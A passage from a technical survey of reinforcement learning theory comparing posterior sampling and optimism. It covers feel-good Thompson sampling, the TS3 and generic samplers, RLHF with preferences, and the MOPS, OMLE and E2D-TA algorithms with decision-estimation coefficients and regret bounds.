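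and follows its greedy policy for the whole episode. The factor $e^{\lambda f_1(s_1)}$ is the feel-good term. Dann and colleagues call it an optimistic prior, because it favours candidates with a high initial value before any data arrive. When $H = 1$, the denominator is the same for every candidate, and the formula reduces to the current-step posterior for bandits.

Each $q_h$ is a probability distribution over $f_h$ for a given $f_{h+1}$, which gives the method its name. Without the feel-good term, the learner could draw the functions one at a time, starting from the last step and fitting each to targets from the function it has just drawn. For linear functions with a Gaussian prior, this procedure is RLSVI with noise variance $\sigma^2 = 1/(2\eta)$. The theory sets $\eta$ to order $1/H^2$, so $\sigma$ is of order $H$, whereas OPT-RLSVI inflates its noise to order $dH^{1.5}$. The feel-good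 term replaces that inflation. But it depends on $f_1$, which the backward pass draws last, so the learner must draw all $H$ functions jointly, and Dann and colleagues know of no provably efficient way to do so.

### What the denominator does

Taking logarithms shows the link to GOLF:

$$\log q_h(f_h \mid f_{h+1}) = \log p_h(f_h) - \eta\left[L_h(f_h, f_{h+1}) - M_h(f_{h+1})\right], \qquad M_h(f_{h+1}) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p_h}\left[e^{-\eta L_h(g, f_{h+1})}\right].$$

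$M_h$ is a soft minimum. For a uniform prior over $N$ functions, it lies between the smallest loss and the smallest loss plus $(\log N)/\eta$. The bracketed term is therefore close to the quantity that GOLF compares with its radius. GOLF discards a candidate when that quantity exceeds the radius, while the sampler reduces the candidate's weight exponentially as the bracketed term grows.

In the double-sampling example from the section on GOLF, the true function assigns 0.5 to an unrewarded action and 1 and 0 to its two equally likely next states. A wrong candidate assigns 0.9 to the action and 0.7 to both states. Suppose the learner has taken the action 1,000 times and reached each state 500 times, $\eta = 0.1$, and the prior is uniform.

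| | True function | Wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 250 | 40 |
| Weight from the loss alone | $e^{-25}$ | $e^{-4}$ |
| $q_h$ if the class for the action is $\{0.5, 0.7, 0.9\}$ | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| $q_h$ if the class for the action is $\{0.5, 0.9\}$ | 1.000 | 0.500 |

With the loss alone, the wrong candidate has more than a billion times as much weight as the true function. Including the denominator gives the true function about 56 times as much weight as the wrong candidate at this step. In the last row, the class does not contain 0.7, the wrong candidate's Bellman update, so completeness fails. The values 0.5 and 0.9 fit the wrong candidate's targets equally well, and that candidate's factor stays at 0.5 however much data the learner collects.

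### The regret proof

For the candidate $f^t$ of episode $t$, let $B_t$ be the sum of its Bellman errors along its own path, and let $G_t = f_1^t(s_1) - V_1^\star(s_1)$ be its initial gap. Let $P_t$ be the sum of its expected squared Bellman errors under all earlier policies. The episode's regret is $B_t - G_t$. Dann and colleagues multiply it by $\lambda$, then subtract and add a multiple of $P_t$:

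$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[B_t - G_t] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda B_t - \tfrac{\eta}{4} P_t\right]}_{\text{decoupling term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{\eta}{4} P_t - \lambda G_t\right]}_{\text{prior-mass term}}.$$

The online decoupling coefficient $K$ bounds the first term. Setting $\mu = \eta/(4\lambda)$ in its defining inequality shows that the decoupling terms of all episodes sum to at most $\lambda^2 K/\eta$. This holds for any sequence of candidates, however the learner draws them.

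The second term does depend on the posterior. As in the proof for GOLF, a candidate's excess loss is its loss minus the loss of its Bellman update, and its average is the squared Bellman error. The loss of the Bellman update does not depend on $f_h$, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of $q_h$. Excess losses, which require knowing the Bellman operator, would therefore give the same posterior.

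The analysis uses realizability to compare the posterior with a distribution concentrated near $Q^\star$. The posterior minimises an objective equal to the expected penalty for excess loss (including the logarithm of the denominator), minus $\lambda$ times the expected gap, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. Its objective value is therefore no greater than that of the comparison distribution. Functions near $Q^\star$ have excess loss and gap close to zero, so the comparison distribution's value is approximately the negative logarithm of the prior mass near $Q^\star$.

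Completeness ensures that the denominator does not cancel the penalty for large errors. In the last row of the table, where completeness fails, the wrong candidate has an excess loss of 40, but every function in the class fits its targets just as badly, so the denominator cancels the penalty. If the class contains a function close to the Bellman update, that function has almost no excess loss, so the logarithm of the denominator is, on average, not much lower than the logarithm of the prior mass near the update.

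Because $f^t$ depends on the past data, its observed losses may understate its expected errors. The divergence from the prior compensates for this. Each loss involves two neighbouring functions, $f_h$ and $f_{h+1}$, so the proof treats odd and even steps separately and assigns each pair half of that pair's divergence from the prior.

Let $\kappa$ be the largest possible sum over steps of the negative log prior mass near a candidate's Bellman update. For a finite class with uniform priors, $\kappa \le \log|\mathcal{F}|$. The prior-mass term is then at most $2\kappa$ per episode, one $\kappa$ for realizability and one for completeness. Apart from small approximation terms,

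$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}(T)] \le \frac{\lambda K}{\eta} + \frac{2\kappa T}{\lambda}.$$

The bandit bound has the same form, but with $\log N$ in place of $2\kappa$, because a one-step problem has no next-step function to update.

In the appendix, Dann and colleagues analyse a family of posteriors with a parameter $\alpha \le 1$ that weakens both the loss and the denominator. For $\alpha < 1$, the completeness part of $\kappa$ averages over next-step functions drawn from the prior instead of depending on the worst one. It can therefore be much smaller when only a few unlikely functions have poorly covered Bellman updates. However, the first term gains a factor of $1/\alpha$.

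### The size of the bound

If all candidate values lie between 0 and $b-1$, the theorem allows $\eta$ up to $0.4/b^2$. The best $\lambda$ is then of order $\sqrt{\kappa T/K}/b$, and the regret is of order

$$b\sqrt{K\kappa T}.$$

If the total reward per episode is at most 1, then $b = 2$ and the regret bound is about $9\sqrt{KT\log|\mathcal{F}|}$. For a linear MDP with $d = H = 10$ and a complete class of 1,000 candidates per step, the bound on $K$ from the section on complexity measures implies that the regret guarantee falls below the trivial bound of $T$ after about 23 million episodes.

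For the full class of linear functions and rewards of at most 1 per step, $b$ is of order $H$, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are both of order $dH$ up to logarithmic factors. The regret is therefore of order

$$H\sqrt{dH \cdot dH \cdot T} = dH^2\sqrt{T}.$$

This bound is smaller than OPT-RLSVI's leading term by a factor of $d\sqrt{H}$ and smaller than LSVI-UCB's bound by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, although both of those algorithms run in polynomial time.

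### Is there a statistical gap between the two principles?

Dann and colleagues write that their results suggest "no statistical efficiency gap" between optimism and posterior sampling, and a comparison with GOLF supports this. If the Bellman eluder dimension is $d$, then $K$ is of order $dH$, and $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is $H\log|\mathcal{F}_h|$, where $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the function class at a single step. Substituting both into $\sqrt{KT\log|\mathcal{F}|}$ gives $H\sqrt{dT\log|\mathcal{F}_h|}$, which is GOLF's rate.

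The optimistic algorithm LSVI-UCB++ improves on $dH^2\sqrt{T}$ by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ in linear MDPs, and VOQL and MQL-UCB achieve the same improvement for some nonlinear classes. All three do so by using variance weights. GOLF, which is also optimistic, lacks these weights too, so the difference is not evidence against sampling itself. However, Li and Gu's variance-aware sampler covers only bandits.

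GOLF's bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, while the bound for conditional posterior sampling holds in expectation and allows rare runs with much larger regret. Dann and colleagues expected a high-probability version to need only a slightly more complicated analysis. The high-probability bounds of Li and colleagues cover only bandits.

A smaller difference is in tuning, since the best $\lambda$ depends on $K$, while GOLF's radius does not depend on the Bellman eluder dimension. If the learner does not know $K$ and sets $\lambda = \sqrt{\kappa T}$, the regret bound grows in proportion to $K$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$.

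The result shows that a learner that favours high initial values when it samples matches one that maximises the initial value over a confidence set. It does not show this for plain posterior sampling. Zhang's two-action example is a one-step case of this algorithm with $\lambda = 0$, and its regret can be linear in $T$.

Conditional posterior sampling needs completeness, as GOLF does. OLIVE and AVE can learn without it, and AVE still has $\sqrt{T}$ regret. The guarantee for conditional posterior sampling also depends on a Q-type coefficient, and Q-type measures can be very large in problems that are easy for other methods, as Dann's contextual bandit illustrated.

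### Two draws for V-type problems

In V-type problems, OLIVE tests candidates with uniformly random actions, which is expensive or impossible when there are very many actions. Agarwal and Zhang replace the random action with a second posterior draw in TS3, short for Two timeScale Two Sample Thompson Sampling. Each episode has four steps:

1. Pick a step $h$ uniformly at random.
2. Draw two candidates $f$ and $f'$ independently from the posterior.
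3. Follow $\pi_f$ before step $h$ and $\pi_{f'}$ from step $h$ onwards.
4. Update the posterior with the transition at step $h$ only.

The first draw determines which states the learner reaches, and the second determines the action it tests there. The analysis assumes that, in any fixed state, a candidate's Bellman error is linear in $m$ features of the action:

$$\mathcal{E}_h(f; s, a) = w_h(f, s)^\top \phi_h(s, a).$$

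The weights may depend on the state in any way, and the learner does not need to know the features. If there are $A$ actions, the assumption always holds with $m = A$. Under this assumption, as in Zhang's bandit analysis, a candidate's error on its own action is small if its squared error is small on actions chosen by independent draws. A low V-type Bellman rank similarly links the states that different policies reach.

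The number of features can be far smaller than the number of actions. Suppose a recommender shows ordered lists of 10 items out of 100. There are about $6 \times 10^{19}$ such lists. If the value of a list is a sum of unknown item values, weighted by the known probability that the user picks each item, then $m$ is of order 1,000 even when an item's value depends on its position. (The state transitions must also have low rank.)

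TS3 uses a cumulative feel-good term and is named for a second sampler inside the first. For each $f$, the inner sampler maintains a distribution over functions $g$ that fit the targets computed from $f$. Its learning rate $\gamma$ is constant, while the outer rate $\eta$ is smaller by a factor of order $\log|\mathcal{F}|$, up to logarithms in $T$. The inner distribution can therefore track the Bellman update of $f$ while the outer posterior changes slowly. The inner terms telescope when summed over episodes, and the penalty for $f$ becomes $\eta$ times its loss minus a soft minimum. Conditional posterior sampling uses the same correction, except that in TS3 the soft minimum uses the faster rate. Agarwal and Zhang avoid the exact minimum because it would make their online analysis unstable.

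### The cost of the second draw

If $d$ is the V-type Bellman rank, and we leave out powers of $H$ and logarithms in $T$, TS3 needs order

$$\frac{d^2 m \log^2|\mathcal{F}|}{\varepsilon^4}$$

episodes to find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy. The optimal dependence on accuracy is $1/\varepsilon^2$, which OLIVE achieves. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the number of episodes by 16 instead of 4. With finitely many actions, $m = A$ and the bound exceeds OLIVE's by a factor of $\log|\mathcal{F}|/\varepsilon^2$, which is about 700 for 1,000 candidates and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

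The slower rate comes from an extra use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality when the proof decouples actions as well as states. This makes the exploration term per episode of order $\lambda^{1/3}$, instead of the usual $\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda$ to balance this term against the estimation term per episode, which is of order $1/(\lambda T)$, then gives an average regret of order $T^{-1/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$. Agarwal and Zhang do not claim that the slower rate is unavoidable.

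If the learner knows the features $\phi_h$, the variant TS2-D recovers the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate. It makes a single draw to reach a state, then chooses the action from a G-optimal design, which is the distribution over actions that minimises the largest variance of the least-squares predictions across actions in that state. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that this largest variance is at most $m$ times the noise variance of one observation. For finitely many actions without shared features, the design is the uniform distribution that OLIVE uses.

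TS2-D needs order $dm\log^2|\mathcal{F}|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In a linear MDP, where $m = d$ and $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is of order $d$, this becomes $d^4/\varepsilon^2$. Converting the regret bound of conditional posterior sampling to an episode count gives only $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. Agarwal and Zhang attribute part of the difference to their V-type analysis and part to a more general setting, in which the whole episode may depend on an initial context.

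That setting can also be an advantage. Suppose each episode takes place in one of $M$ environments, and the initial context identifies which one. OLIVE averages errors across environments, so the Bellman rank can grow by a factor of $M$ and OLIVE's sample complexity by a factor of $M^2$. TS3 uses squared errors, which cannot cancel between environments, and its bound does not grow with $M$, but it requires completeness.

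TS3 has a PAC guarantee rather than a regret bound, because the theorem bounds the regret of $\pi_f$, while the learner follows a combination of $\pi_f$ and $\pi_{f'}$. After $T$ episodes, the learner outputs one of the policies $\pi_f$ at random.

### A generic sampler

Zhong and colleagues use one posterior for a much wider range of problems:

$$p_t(f) \propto p_0(f)\, \exp\left(\gamma V_f + \sum_h \ell_h(f; \mathcal{D}_t)\right).$$

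Here $V_f$ is the optimal initial value that hypothesis $f$ predicts, $\gamma$ is the strength of the feel-good term, and $\ell_h$ scores how well $f$ fits the data $\mathcal{D}_t$. The user supplies the score and a rule for collecting data. For Q-type value functions, the score is the logarithm of the normalised likelihood above, and the method reduces to conditional posterior sampling. For V-type problems with $A$ actions, the learner runs $H$ episodes per draw, one for each step $h$, and takes a uniformly random action at that step.

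Let $K$ now be the generalized eluder coefficient for the chosen error and data-collecting rule. For a finite class with bounded losses, and a generalized form of completeness where the score uses squared Bellman errors, the expected regret is of order

$$\sqrt{K H T \log|\mathcal{F}|}.$$

Zhong and colleagues measure the regret of each draw's greedy policy, although the learner may collect data with a different policy. In V-type problems, their bound therefore excludes the reward lost by taking uniformly random actions. The bound still yields a PAC guarantee if the number of draws is multiplied by $H$, the number of episodes per draw, to get the total number of episodes.

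The table compares such guarantees when the total reward is at most 1. It omits powers of $H$ and logarithms other than $\log|\mathcal{F}|$. All six methods assume completeness.

| Method | Principle | Problems | Episodes for accuracy $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOLF, Q-type | Optimism | Q-type | $d\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Conditional posterior sampling | Sampling | Q-type | $d\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
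| GOLF, V-type | Optimism | V-type, $A$ actions | $dA\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Generic sampler | Sampling | V-type, $A$ actions | $dA\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| TS3 | Sampling | V-type, $m$ unknown action features | $d^2m\log^2\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert/\varepsilon^4$ |
| TS2-D | Sampling | V-type, $m$ known action features | $dm\log^2\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |

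The agreement between sampling and optimism therefore extends to V-type problems with few actions, as long as the learner collects its data with random actions.

### Problems with hidden states

The generic sampler also covers partially observed problems, where the learner's observations may not reveal the state. In the worst case, learning such a problem takes exponentially many episodes in $H$, even with only two hidden states. Zhong and colleagues define a tractable class using predictive state representations, which describe a situation by the probabilities of future observations under given actions. The hypotheses are models, and the score is the log-likelihood of whole trajectories.

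The regret bound is polynomial in the rank of the representation, the number of actions, $H$ and $1/\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ means that errors in the predictive state affect later predictions less. The bound does not depend directly on the number of possible observations, though a larger observation space may require a larger model class.

For example, suppose there are two hidden states, and each observation matches the true state with probability $q$. The smaller singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities is $2q - 1$, and $\alpha$ is $(2q-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The bound grows like $1/\alpha^2$, so it is about 16 times larger for $q = 0.6$ than for $q = 0.9$.

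In a second class of partially observed problems, the learner is restricted to policies that remember only the last few observations and actions. The next observation can depend on the whole history, so there is no well-defined Bellman update on this short memory, and completeness has no natural counterpart. Zhong and colleagues instead run each exploration policy many times and average the residuals before squaring, which removes most of the noise, as in OLIVE. These batches use many episodes, and the regret after $n$ episodes is of order $n^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$.

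### Learning from preferences

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* applies posterior sampling over value functions to preference-based learning. In this setting, the learner generates two trajectories per episode, and a person or another system reports which one is better. The learner never sees rewards. The probability of preferring the first trajectory is $\Phi(r - r')$, where $r$ and $r'$ are the total rewards of the two trajectories and $\Phi$ is an increasing function, such as the logistic curve.

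In each episode, the learner draws a value function from the posterior without a feel-good term. It then generates two trajectories, one with the new greedy policy and one with the previous episode's policy. Each policy is used at most twice, so the total regret of both trajectories is at most about twice that of the new policies.

The regret is Bayesian because the proof matches the distributions of the true and sampled value functions. The bound is of order $H\sqrt{dT\beta}$, where $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension and $\beta$ contains the logarithm of the class size and the squared inverse of the smallest slope of $\Phi$. The bound therefore grows in proportion to the inverse slope. With rewards of at most 1 per step, two trajectories can differ by $H$ in total reward, and at that difference the logistic curve has a slope of about $e^{-H}$. For $H = 10$, the inverse slope is about 22,000,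 although the paper gives it as 2 for the logistic curve.

Another problem is that the likelihood depends on the transition probabilities, because the reward implied by a value function is the current value minus the expected next-step value. The main analysis assumes that the learner knows these probabilities. The paper suggests estimating them from visit counts, but these counts provide little information when states rarely repeat.

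The guarantee also requires realizability and completeness for an enlarged class that contains every posterior average the algorithm might produce. A linear class stays linear under this enlargement, but a finite class may become large because $T$ yes-or-no preferences have $2^T$ possible outcomes, each with its own posterior. The logarithm of the class size can then grow in proportion to $T$, and according to the paper, the regret bound may become linear in $T$.

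## Posterior sampling, maximum likelihood and minimax planning over models

GOLF and conditional posterior sampling must correct for noise that differs between candidate value functions. Candidate models all predict the same observed next states, so the learner can rank them by likelihood without such a correction. It still has to turn this ranking into a policy. Chen, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, analyse three ways to do so:

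- Model-based Optimistic Posterior Sampling (MOPS) draws a model from a posterior with a value bonus. Agarwal and Zhang introduced it in *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling*.
- Optimistic Maximum Likelihood Estimation (OMLE) follows the model with the highest optimal value among those whose likelihood is close to the best.
- Estimation-to-Decisions with Tempered Aggregation (E2D-TA), which Chen and colleagues propose, solves a minimax problem over policies.

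### Three updates from one likelihood

Running a policy $\pi$ in a model $M$ produces a trajectory $o$ of states and actions with distribution $P_M^\pi$, and a vector $R_M(o)$ of expected rewards, one for each step. Write $V_M(\pi)$ for the expected total reward, which is at most 1, and $\pi_M$ for the best policy in $M$. The true model is $M^\star$. Before episode $t$, each model has the score

$$\ell_t(M) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\left[ a \log P_M^{\pi_i}(o_i) - b\,\|r_i - R_M(o_i)\|^2 \right].$$

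The log-likelihood of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of its transitions, plus terms for the policy's actions. These action terms are the same for every model. The table shows the three updates for a finite class with a uniform prior.

| Algorithm | $a$, $b$ | Computed from the data | Policy for episode $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPS | 1/6, 0.6 | $q_t(M) \propto \exp\left(\ell_t(M) + (t-1)V_M(\pi_M)/\gamma\right)$ | $\pi_{M_t}$ for a draw $M_t \sim q_t$ |
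| OMLE | 1, 1 | $\mathcal{C}_t = \{M : \ell_t(M) \ge \max_{M'}\ell_t(M') - \beta\}$ | $\pi_M$ for the $M \in \mathcal{C}_t$ with the highest $V_M(\pi_M)$ |
| E2D-TA | 1/3, 1/3 | $q_t(M) \propto \exp\left(\ell_t(M)\right)$ | A draw from the distribution $p_t$ that solves the minimax problem below |

The bonus in MOPS is Zhang's cumulative feel-good term with $\lambda = 1/\gamma$. OMLE is the counterpart of GOLF and replaces GOLF's radius with a likelihood margin $\beta = 3\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$. The posterior in E2D-TA contains no bonus, so all exploration comes from the choice of $p_t$.

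### Hellinger distance

The analysis needs a measure of how easily data can tell two models apart. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is

$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_o \left(\sqrt{P(o)} - \sqrt{Q(o)}\right)^2.$$

The squared Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. It is about 0.21 between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Foster and Rakhlin give two reasons for using it. It is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so methods that fit models by likelihood can control it. It is also at least the squared total variation distance, so if it is small, no test on a single observation can reliably tell the two distributions apart.

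Reinforcement learning needs only the mean rewards, so Chen and colleagues treat them separately:

$$D^2(M(\pi), M'(\pi)) = D_H^2\left(P_M^\pi, P_{M'}^\pi\right) + \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P_M^\pi}\|R_M(o) - R_{M'}(o)\|^2.$$

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster, Kakade and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). It is the value of a game. The learner chooses a distribution $p$ over policies, and an opponent then chooses the true model. The learner pays its regret but gets credit for information, at a rate $\gamma > 0$. Chen and colleagues define the game relative to a distribution $q$ over models, which represents the learner's current estimate:

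$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(q) = \inf_{p}\,\sup_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p}\left[ V_M(\pi_M) - V_M(\pi) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{M' \sim q}\, D^2(M(\pi), M'(\pi)) \right].$$

The coefficient $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ of the class is the supremum over all $q$. In each episode, E2D-TA plays the minimising $p$ for $q = q_t$.

For a bandit with $A$ unrelated arms, Foster and Rakhlin solve a version of this game that uses squared differences in mean reward. If $\hat f$ is the estimated reward function, the optimal distribution is

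$$p(a) = \frac{1}{\lambda + 4\gamma\left(\max_{a'}\hat f(a') - \hat f(a)\right)},$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The value of the game is $(A-1)/(4\gamma)$. With two arms and estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, the learner plays the worse-looking arm 11% of the time for $\gamma = 10$ and 1.2% of the time for $\gamma = 100$. A higher rate means that a small amount of exploration earns enough credit.

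The regret bound follows almost directly from the definition. The true model is one of the opponent's options, so the expected regret in episode $t$ is at most $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma$ plus $\gamma$ times the information term for $M^\star$. Over $T$ episodes, these information terms add up to the estimation error

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p_t}\mathbb{E}_{M \sim q_t}\, D^2(M^\star(\pi), M(\pi)).$$

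Chen and colleagues show that this sum is at most $10\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

That bound depends on tempering, which multiplies the log-likelihood by a factor $a < 1$. Over one episode, the ratio $P_M(o)/P_{M^\star}(o)$ has mean 1 under the true model $M^\star$, provided $M$ assigns zero probability to outcomes that are impossible under $M^\star$. The square root of the ratio has mean $1 - D_H^2/2$. A wrong model's weight relative to the true model's therefore shrinks on average when $a = 1/2$, but not under the exact posterior, where $a = 1$.

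The standard guarantee for the exact posterior applies only to its average prediction. Suppose a coin is fair, and the posterior puts half its weight on a heads probability of 0.9 and half on 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, which is correct, but any model drawn from the posterior is wrong.

### Coefficients for MOPS and OMLE

The posterior sampling coefficient governs MOPS:

$$\mathrm{psc}_\gamma = \sup_{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{M \sim q}\mathbb{E}_{M' \sim q}\left[ V_M(\pi_M) - V_{M^\star}(\pi_M) - \gamma D^2(M^\star(\pi_{M'}), M(\pi_{M'})) \right].$$

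It compares how much a model overpromises on its own policy with how wrong it is on the policy of an independent draw. It is the model-based relative of Zhang's single-round decoupling coefficient. The maximum likelihood estimation coefficient for OMLE uses sequences of models instead, like the online decoupling coefficient:

$$\mathrm{mlec}_{\gamma,T} = \sup_{M_1,\dots,M_T} \frac{1}{T}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V_{M_t}(\pi_{M_t}) - V_{M^\star}(\pi_{M_t})\right) - \gamma \max\left\{1,\ \max_{t \le T}\sum_{i<t} D^2(M^\star(\pi_{M_i}), M_t(\pi_{M_i}))\right\} \right].$$

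With probability at least $1-\delta$, Chen and colleagues prove these bounds for finite realizable classes:

| Algorithm | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| E2D-TA | $T\,\mathrm{dec}_\gamma + 10\gamma\log(\lvert\mathcal{M}\rvert/\delta)$ |
| MOPS | $T\left(\mathrm{psc}_{\gamma/6} + 2/\gamma\right) + 4\gamma\log(\lvert\mathcal{M}\rvert/\delta)$ |
| OMLE | $T\,\mathrm{mlec}_{\gamma,T} + 12\gamma\log(\lvert\mathcal{M}\rvert/\delta)$, for every $\gamma > 0$ |

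If the relevant coefficient is at most $d/\gamma$, the best choice of $\gamma$ gives regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}$ for all three algorithms. The constants are similar, at about 6 for E2D-TA, 10 for MOPS and 7 for OMLE. OMLE is easier to tune because $\gamma$ appears only in its analysis. MOPS and E2D-TA need a value of $\gamma$ to run, and the best value depends on the coefficient.

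For MOPS and E2D-TA, "regret" in these bounds is still an average over the learner's draw of a policy in each episode. The bounds hold with high probability over the data, but the policies actually drawn could have higher regret. A standard concentration argument bounds their regret too, adding $\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)/2}$ to the bound and $\delta$ to the failure probability. For a million episodes and $\delta = 0.01$, the extra term is about 1,500. With this addition, MOPS has a high-probability regret bound, while the bound for conditional posterior sampling over value functions holds only in expectation. OMLE does not randomise, so it doesn't need this correction.

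### From one coefficient to the next

A small value of a modified OMLE coefficient implies a small MOPS coefficient, which in turn implies a small decision-estimation coefficient.

The modified form, $\widetilde{\mathrm{mlec}}$, replaces the largest accumulated past error in the sequence by the average over the sequence, which makes the coefficient larger. For every sequence length $K$,

$$\mathrm{psc}_\gamma \le \widetilde{\mathrm{mlec}}_{\gamma,K} + (\gamma+1)\sqrt{\frac{2\log(\min\{|\Pi|, |\mathcal{M}|\}+1)}{K}},$$

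where $\Pi$ is the set of policies. The proof draws $K$ independent models from the worst distribution $q$ and treats them as a sequence. With high probability, averages over the sequence are close to averages under $q$. The sampling error falls to order $1/\gamma$ only when $K$ is of order $\gamma^4$, up to a logarithm, so the modified coefficient must be small for long sequences.

If the set of policies is finite, then also

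$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma \le \sup_{M^\star \in \mathcal{M}} \mathrm{psc}_{\gamma/6} + \frac{2(H+1)}{\gamma}.$$

This proof uses the minimax theorem, which lets the opponent move first. The opponent commits to a distribution over true models, and the learner, who knows that distribution, draws an independent model from it and follows that model's best policy. This is posterior sampling, and its regret in the game reduces to the quantity inside $\mathrm{psc}$ plus a small error. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* uses the same argument for bandits. The argument shows that a good distribution over policies exists but does not construct one, because the learner in the real problem does not know the opponent's distribution.

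Optimism is also a strategy for the game. Foster and Rakhlin show that if the opponent can choose only models in the current confidence set, the optimistic action bounds the value of the game by the width of the set at that action. Optimism and posterior sampling are therefore two of the possible strategies, and for some model classes another strategy is much better.

### An arm that reveals the best arm

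Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary arms, of which one gives reward 1 and the rest give 0.5. Another arm gives reward 0 but displays the number of the best arm. The model class contains one model for each possible best arm. Rewards have no noise and are part of the observation, so pulling an ordinary arm once shows whether it is the best.

The optimal value is 1 in every model, so the bonus in MOPS has no effect and OMLE chooses among tied models. The revealing arm is not optimal in any model, so neither algorithm ever plays it. Both try the ordinary arms until they find the best one. If each ordinary arm is equally likely to be the best, this takes 499.5 wrong pulls on average, each losing 0.5, for a total loss of about 250.

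In the first round of E2D-TA with $\gamma = 1$, $q_1$ is uniform. The table gives the terms of the game, which are the same whichever model the opponent chooses.

| Choice | Regret | Information | Regret minus information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing arm | 1 | 1.998 | −0.998 |
| Random ordinary arm | 0.4995 | 0.004 | 0.4955 |

The revealing arm produces a different display under each model, so the squared distance is 2 for 999 of the 1,000 models in $q_1$. An ordinary arm can distinguish two models only if it is the best arm in one of them. E2D-TA therefore plays the revealing arm, learns the true model, and plays the best arm from then on, for a total loss of 1.

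The coefficients differ just as sharply. At $\gamma = 1$, the learner can keep the value of the game at zero or below for any $q$. If one model has more than half the weight, it plays that model's best arm, and otherwise it plays the revealing arm. So $\mathrm{dec}_\gamma = 0$ for all $\gamma \ge 1$, and the regret theorem with $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ gives a bound of about 99, however long the learner runs. For MOPS, take $q$ uniform over the 999 wrong models. Each promises 0.5 more than its arm pays, and an independent draw exposes it only once in 999 times. The result is

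$$\mathrm{psc}_\gamma = \max\left\{0,\ 0.5 - \frac{2\gamma}{999}\right\},$$

which stays positive until $\gamma$ is about 250. OMLE has the same difficulty, because a sequence can run through all 999 wrong models without any earlier pull counting against the next one.

In Zhang's two-action example, plain posterior sampling fails in one particular environment, and adding a feel-good term fixes the problem. Here the loss of 250 is an average over a uniform prior, and favoring high values cannot help because the useful action has a low value in every model.

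The example simplifies Foster and Rakhlin's "cheating code", which adapts earlier constructions, including one in *Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (2020). In their version, $\log_2 A$ revealing arms give rewards of 0 or −1, which together encode the index of the best of $A$ arms in binary. With noisy rewards, optimism has regret of order at least $\sqrt{AT}$, and so does posterior sampling under its worst prior. A learner that pulls the revealing arms first has regret of only about $\log_2 A$, up to a smaller logarithmic factor.

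Foster and Rakhlin bound the coefficient by playing the estimated best arm most of the time and a random revealing arm with small probability $\varepsilon = 2\log_2(A)/\gamma$. Any model with a different best arm differs from the estimate in at least one binary digit, so this exploration gives an information credit of at least 2, which cancels the largest possible regret. The coefficient is therefore of order $\log_2(A)/\gamma$, and the generic regret bound is $\sqrt{\log_2(A)\,T\log|\mathcal{F}|}$. With $A = |\mathcal{F}| = 1{,}024$, this is about $8\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants, compared with $32\sqrt{T}$ for optimism.

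This failure requires a class that links observations under a poor policy to rewards elsewhere, and many standard classes have no such link. Chen and colleagues show that if a class's Bellman errors have low eluder dimension $d$ and the learner can measure them with its greedy policies, all three coefficients are at most of order $dH^2/\gamma$, up to logarithms and a class-dependent constant. This gives all three algorithms regret of order $dH^{1.5}\sqrt{T}$ on linear mixture problems.

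The minimax approach can also help when there is no revealing arm. For rewards of the form $1 - \max\{\theta^\top a, 0\}$ with $d$ parameters, the eluder dimension can be exponential in $d$, but Foster and Rakhlin report a decision-estimation coefficient of order $d^4/\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors.

### A lower bound for every algorithm

A large decision-estimation coefficient implies that a problem is hard, because Foster and Rakhlin show that a version of it bounds the regret of every algorithm from below. Their upper and lower bounds match up to the error from estimating the model. A problem with a large eluder dimension or posterior sampling coefficient can still be easy, as the revealing arm illustrates.

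For $A$ unrelated arms, the generic bound is a factor of $\sqrt{A}$ above the optimal rate. The coefficient is of order $A/\gamma$ and the logarithm of the covering number of the class is also of order $A$, which gives a bound of $A\sqrt{T}$.

For PAC guarantees, Chen and colleagues define an explorative coefficient, in which the learner chooses one distribution for exploring and another for its output:

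$$\mathrm{edec}_\gamma(q) = \inf_{p_{\mathrm{exp}},\,p_{\mathrm{out}}}\,\sup_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p_{\mathrm{out}}}\left[V_M(\pi_M) - V_M(\pi)\right] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p_{\mathrm{exp}}}\mathbb{E}_{M' \sim q}\,D^2(M(\pi), M'(\pi)) \right\}.$$

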